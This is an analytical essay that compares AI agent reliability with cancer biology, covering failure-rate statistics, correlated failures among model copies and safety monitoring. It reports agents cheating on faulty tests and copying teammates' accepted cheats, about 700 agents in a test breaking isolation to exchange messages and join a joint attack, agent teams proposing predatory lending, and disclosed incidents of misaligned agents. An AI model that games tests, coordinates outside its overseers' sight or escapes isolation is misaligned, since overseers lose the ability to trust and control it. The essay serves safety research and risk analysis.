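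Growth can also be too fast for the defences to keep up. Compton and colleagues suggest that cancer suppression may lag behind when bodies evolve to be larger quickly. Tollis and colleagues offer duck-billed dinosaurs as a possible example, since some reached full size in as little as eight years. Researchers found a cancer that had spread in one of the 16 *Edmontosaurus* specimens they examined, and no malignant tumours in other groups of dinosaurs. A single tumour is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible, and the number of AI agents can grow far faster than any dinosaur did.

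The worrying lesson is that an optimiser produces only what it selects for. People would like to reach ninety without cancer, but natural selection favoured having descendants, which depends much less on avoiding cancer after about fifty. AI developers also keep the systems that do well by some measure, such as test scores or user approval. A flaw that appears only after an agent has worked for years, or only where nobody checks, would have little effect on that measure. Like cancer at seventy, it could be common even if the selection process had succeeded at what it was selecting for.

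Animal breeders resemble AI developers more than natural selection does, because they choose the traits they want and get results quickly. Their record is not encouraging. The Institute of Cancer Research notes that cancer rates have risen sharply in hens bred to lay eggs constantly and in large, heavy dogs. The hens get cancer in the ovaries and the dogs in the long bones, which are the parts that breeding changed. The breeders got the eggs and the size they selected for. They presumably didn't want the cancers, but they weren't selecting against them.

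A developer can avoid the breeders' mistake by testing for the harms that matter, including those that appear late. This is an advantage over natural selection, which can't be directed at the harms of old age. But the developer has to know what to test for, whereas natural selection selects against genes that cause fatal cancer in young animals even if nobody has identified the disease.

Natural selection also took a vast number of deaths to improve defences against cancer. Suppose a new defence saves one animal in a thousand from dying of cancer before it breeds. In a simple model, the defence takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 1 percent of a population to 99 percent. With ten thousand animals in each generation, 92 million live during that time, and about 46,000 of them die young of cancers that the defence would have prevented. Elephants and whales got their protection through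 many small improvements that spread this way.

AI developers can learn from survivable failures much faster, since they can run an agent through thousands of simulated tasks in a day. But for a disaster that would end civilisation, they would have to reach the required reliability before the first real trial, which no lineage of animals has had to do.

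## How AI failure rates compare, and whether AI failures are independent

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. Over five months the system reviewed tens of millions of records, each covering one agent's work on one task. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of which came from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity.

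If "tens of millions" means 30 million, there was about one moderate alert for every 30,000 tasks. These alerts are probably less like cancers than like the mutant clones that nearly everyone carries by middle age, most of which never become dangerous. An alert at the highest level is a better match for a cancer. There were none, but that doesn't mean the failure rate is zero.

### How much a clean record proves

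If *N* independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from the formula that turns a per-division rate into a lifetime risk. At a failure rate of *p*, the chance of getting through *N* trials without a failure is about exp(−*pN*), which is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*N* and lower when *p* is higher.

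For 30 million tasks, 3/*N* is one in ten million. The real rate could be far lower, but this record can't show it. Showing that AI tasks go wrong as rarely as one in 2.5 × 10¹⁶, the cancer rate that simple division gives, would take about 7.5 × 10¹⁶ clean trials. At OpenAI's pace of 30 million tasks in five months, that is about a billion years. (Counting actions or tokens instead of tasks would shorten the wait, but only by padding the denominator.)

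Biologists can measure such a tiny rate without inspecting each cell division because bodies contain so many dividing cells and most dangerous cancers eventually become noticeable. In a hundred human lifetimes, cells divide about 10¹⁸ times and produce about fifty cancers. AI developers could also estimate very low rates by counting accidents among an enormous number of agents in use, but only after those accidents had happened.

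The comparison depends on which unit we match to a coding task. A human body starts a cancer about once in 1.4 million hours of life. OpenAI's limit of one in ten million is about seven times lower than that rate if we treat a task as an hour of work, but 2.5 billion times higher than the body's rate per cell division if we treat it as a division. Neither match is obviously right, so we can't tell from the record whether OpenAI's agents are more or less reliable than human cells.

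The rule of three also assumes that the monitor would have caught every failure. If it caught only one in ten, 30 million records would count as only 3 million, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to one in a million. Missed failures are a practical worry. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two newly disclosed incidents as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026).

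Given these incidents, March's count of zero isn't a reliable guide to the current state of OpenAI's agents. The March count may still have been correct, because the incidents may have involved agents that the monitoring didn't cover, and "critical" may not mean the same as the highest level in March.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning more from the test queries than how many of them led to failures.

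A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a safe answer can occasionally get a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by repeating the query many times, or often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Researchers can therefore learn which queries were more likely to produce a harmful answer, even from a test in which every answer was safe.

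The forecast uses only the ten riskiest queries in the test. Write *Q*(*n*) for the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, the quantity

−log(−log *Q*(*n*))

rises roughly in a straight line as log *n* increases. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

The result is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose that the riskiest query in a hundred has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and that the riskiest in a thousand has a one in ten thousand chance. The number of zeros has gone from six to four, so it has shrunk by a third. On the straight line, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase:

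| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces a harmful answer | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

When the risks of all the queries are added up, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 0.02 percent for a thousand queries and about 10 percent for a hundred thousand. A hundred times as many queries bring roughly 600 times the risk, because a larger sample is likely to include worse queries than any in the test. The average risk in a small test would have understated the risk at larger scale, just as the colon cancer rate at age twenty understates the risk later in life.

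To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries at a time and tried to predict the worst from a small part of them. Some queries asked for help in making dangerous substances. Other tests checked whether a model given different instructions would choose answers that increased its own power or kept it from being switched off. When the researchers forecast the risk among 90,000 queries from 900, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of the misuse cases. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. Across a wider range of sizes, the forecasts for the worst query were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

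The longest forecasts covered a thousand times as many queries as the test. Stretching a 30-million-task record by the same factor gives 3 × 10¹⁰ tasks, which is almost a million times smaller than 2.5 × 10¹⁶. The method also assumes that people will send the same sorts of queries in use as in the test, but real attackers adapt. The developer also has to name the harmful behaviour in advance. So forecasting can extend a safety test a long way, but it can't show whether an AI model fails as rarely as a cell division does.

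### A thousand agents that fail separately or together

Everything so far assumes that trials are independent. That is a reasonable simplification for most cancers, because the accidents that start a tumour happen in one line of cells, and other cells don't share them. But all copies of an AI model have the same weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds), so they all share the same flaws.

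Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure this month. The agents might fail independently, or they might all fail together because of a shared flaw.

| | The agents fail separately | The agents fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none fails | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that at least 100 fail | practically zero | 1% |
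| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

The two companies have the same average failure rate but are not equally safe. The company whose agents fail independently has about ten failures every month and can plan for them. The other will probably go several years without any trouble and then lose everything at once, in what engineers call a common-cause failure.

When failures share causes, a clean record is also weaker evidence that failures are rare. If the 1,000 agents always fail together, a month without a failure counts as only one clean trial. OpenAI's agents worked on different things, so their 30 million tasks are presumably not all repeats of one another. But the tasks must count as fewer than 30 million independent trials, and nobody outside the company can tell how many fewer.

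### A defect in every cell

The closest parallel in the human body is Li-Fraumeni syndrome, which is caused by an inherited mutation in the protective gene TP53. According to *Women's health across the reproductive lifespan*, between one person in 3,000 and one in 10,000 carries one. In most other people, a cell has to lose its working copies of the gene by chance.

The effect on lifetime risk is enormous. *Clinical implications of germline mutations in breast cancer* gives estimates of the share of carriers who have not yet had cancer at different ages:

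| Age | Women without cancer | Men without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65% | 83% |
| 45 | 33% | 63% |
| 60 | 3% | 22% |

Breast cancer accounts for most of the difference between the sexes. Risk estimates vary with the study and the exact defect. *Clinical Heterogeneity of a TP53 Variant in a Consanguineous Omani Family* puts men's risk by the age of fifty at 68 percent, twenty times the 3.4 percent for American men in general, and reports that a third of the tumours appear before the age of twenty. *New Germline TP53 Variant Detected After Radiotherapy-Induced Angiosarcoma of the Chest Wall* reports that a variant common in Brazil carries a lifetime risk of 80 percent for women and 47 percent for men.

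Yet the failure rate per cell division is still very low. If only 3 percent of women with the syndrome reach sixty without cancer, the formula implies an average of about 3.5 malignancies per woman by that age. Their cells have divided about 7 × 10¹⁵ times by then, so roughly one division in two quadrillion has started a cancer. An optimist who relied on this rate could miss a serious defect in every cell of the body, even though people with the defect are almost certain to get cancer.

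Even so, the cells of someone with Li-Fraumeni syndrome don't all turn cancerous at once. The shared defect removes one safeguard, but each line of cells still needs further mutations of its own, so tumours arise separately. In one study of 200 people from affected families, 15 percent developed a second cancer, 4 percent a third and 2 percent a fourth. For all 1,000 agents to fail in the same month, they would need to share a trigger as well as a defect. Cells rarely share a trigger, but AI agents easily can, because the same message, software update or badly designed task may reach all of them within minutes.

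### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI models' failures can fall anywhere between complete independence and complete agreement, and researchers have begun to measure where they do. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small language model bet against each other on fifty questions, each with one true and one false answer. They measured how closely the copies' errors matched and found a value of 0.70, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the copies always err together.

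With a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, *N* agents are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones when their judgements are averaged. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 are worth 1.38 independent agents, and a thousand are worth 1.43. Adding more copies can never take the number above 1/*ρ*. In the experiment, the market of ten was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single copy working alone 70.2 percent, so the extra nine contributed nothing.

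Some of this similarity comes from training. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after training it to give answers people prefer. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one almost nine times as large. Developers use this kind of training to make models better behaved, so training that improves alignment may also make failures less independent.

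Errors are only partly independent even when the models come from different companies. In the same experiments, the errors of different model families had a correlation of 0.40. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had built them.

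*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, in the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions about future events. Those correlations may partly reflect the unpredictability of the events rather than defects the models share. If three perfect forecasters all give an event a 10 percent chance and it happens, all three are wrong by the same amount. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem because the right answers were already available.

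This bears on the hope that several layers of protection can make disaster extremely unlikely. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that such designs rely on their parts failing under different conditions, and that a different maker or architecture is only weak evidence of this. Suppose that two AI overseers check every action of an agent, and each misses 1 percent of the dangerous ones:

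| Correlation between their mistakes | Dangerous actions that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.40 (different models, in the betting experiment) | 1 in 250 |
| 0.70 (copies of one model) | 1 in 140 |
| 1 (always the same mistakes) | 1 in 100 |

A second overseer would cut the number of missed actions by a factor of a hundred if it were independent of the first, but by less than half if it were a copy. These figures use correlations from quiz questions that the models often got wrong, and rare safety failures might be more or less correlated. But a safety case that multiplies failure rates, as in the calculation where five techniques leave a one in ten billion chance of disaster, needs evidence that the techniques fail independently.

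### When one failure leads to another

Failures can also depend on each other because one agent influences the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to see whether cheating spreads. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

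Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A company that tested these agents one at a time would have underestimated by a factor of thirteen how often they cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

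Agents sometimes copied a teammate's cheat even after it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a teammate's cheat copied it, probably because the record showed a method that worked, even if it also showed that the method was forbidden.

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Cheating spread outwards from that agent. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. In networks where the honest agents said nothing, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later.

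Cancer has no close equivalent to this, but it is the kind of contagion that the forum post about robot swarms feared.

Two of Vaid's results are more encouraging. First, when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating didn't carry over. It did carry over in a different experiment, where agents kept the same conversation open. There, 70 percent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, against 32 percent of those who hadn't. Second, warnings spread too. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but one warning from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

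The results also depend heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The networks used copies of a single OpenAI model that was unusually easy to influence. All the tasks were programming problems with a deliberate fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages are not estimates for agents in ordinary use.

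### Seven hundred agents and one attack

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case outside an experiment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff and a researcher from another group to OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then took part in the attack.

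By the rule used for cancer, where a tumour of a billion cells counts once, this was one failure, because the agents were carrying out a single joint attack. Counting each agent separately gives 700 failures. If 20,000 agents were running, the failure rate is one in 20,000 by the first count and about one in 29 by the second. A monitoring report needs to give both rates to show that the agents seldom did this and that, when it happened, hundreds did it together.

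It is harder to say whether the misbehaviour spread from agent to agent. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some gave work to others, so they clearly influenced each other. But METR found that the agents looking for a way to cheat were usually ones that had received an impossible task by mistake. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that an agent was unlikely to discover the message board unless it was already exploring how to cheat. So the 1,200 agents were probably not a fair sample. They shared a trigger before they communicated, and the messages may have strengthened an existing tendency.

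Under either explanation, the failures are not independent, but the remedies differ. Better isolation would stop agents from influencing each other, but a thousand isolated agents could still all respond to an impossible task by looking for a way around it.

But agents that share a model don't all behave alike. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the message board. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes another incident, in which 86 percent of the agents did not cheat. Agents with identical weights can still see different things and make different random choices, so a correlation of 1 is too pessimistic for them.

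### Good agents in a bad organisation

A group of agents can also fail without a defective member or a bad example to copy. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave the same twelve tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. The agents acted as business consultants in ten tasks and wrote software in the other two. In each task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one.

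The teams did better than single agents at business and worse at ethics. In one task, which Shen and colleagues describe in a shorter account of the research, a regional bank wanted to make more money from loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve people's finances instead. The team proposed finding customers in poor neighbourhoods and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business, while the team scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business.

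Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical. But 78 percent of the gap remained when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. People who rated 74 of the consultants' proposals without knowing their source also found the teams' work less ethical.

The researchers read the agents' messages to find out why. Managers had split each task into narrow pieces, and an agent that only had to search the web or project the profits seldom considered whether the whole plan was harmful. Some agents objected by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped including those agents. This is a little like Levin's account of cancer as cells losing contact with the body, although here every agent was still doing its job.

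Tests of the individual agents would not have predicted this, which is a problem for anyone counting failures. The cancer formula adds up the risks of single cell divisions, but an organisation of agents can have a risk that none of the agents has on its own.

### Fixing every copy at once

A shared defect is dangerous because every copy of an AI has it, but this also means that a developer who finds it can correct every copy. If a thousand AI agents had a thousand unrelated flaws, somebody would have to find and fix each one. Doctors can't repair TP53 in 30 trillion cells, so people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome depend on frequent screening, which has considerably improved their prospects but doesn't correct the defect.

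Testing is also easier when copies are alike. If a flaw reliably appears in a certain situation, testing one copy in that situation is as good as testing them all.

Shen and colleagues provide some evidence that a better model can improve whole teams. They repeated their experiments with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically tested for safety when acting as an agent. These were the differences in ethics score between a team and a single agent:

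| Setting | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Business consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Deciding which intensive-care patients to treat | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Recommending news articles | −0.14 | −0.14 |

The gap between teams and single agents nearly vanished in two settings. In the third, the news task, both recommended less misinformation than before, but the teams were still worse by the same amount. So a change can apply to every copy and still not work fully in every situation. Some OpenAI models showed little or no gap even before the change, which suggests that teams can avoid it.

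Whether a fix comes in time depends mostly on how the flaw is triggered. Suppose a flaw causes harm in one task in a million, and a company's agents complete a million tasks a day. If the triggers occur at random, there will be about one failure a day. A developer who notices the first failure and corrects the model within a day will have had only one or two. A developer who takes two months to notice, which is plausible given the incidents that OpenAI disclosed late, will have had about sixty. But if a single message triggers the flaw in every agent that reads it, a thousand agents may fail before anyone notices the first failure. A fix would then prevent only later disasters, if people were still able to make one.

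A developer can correct only the copies of its model that it controls. It can't recall a model whose weights other people have downloaded, and it couldn't correct an agent that had copied itself to someone else's computer. If models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, they may well share some defects, and each company would have to find and repair them separately unless the first to do so told its competitors.
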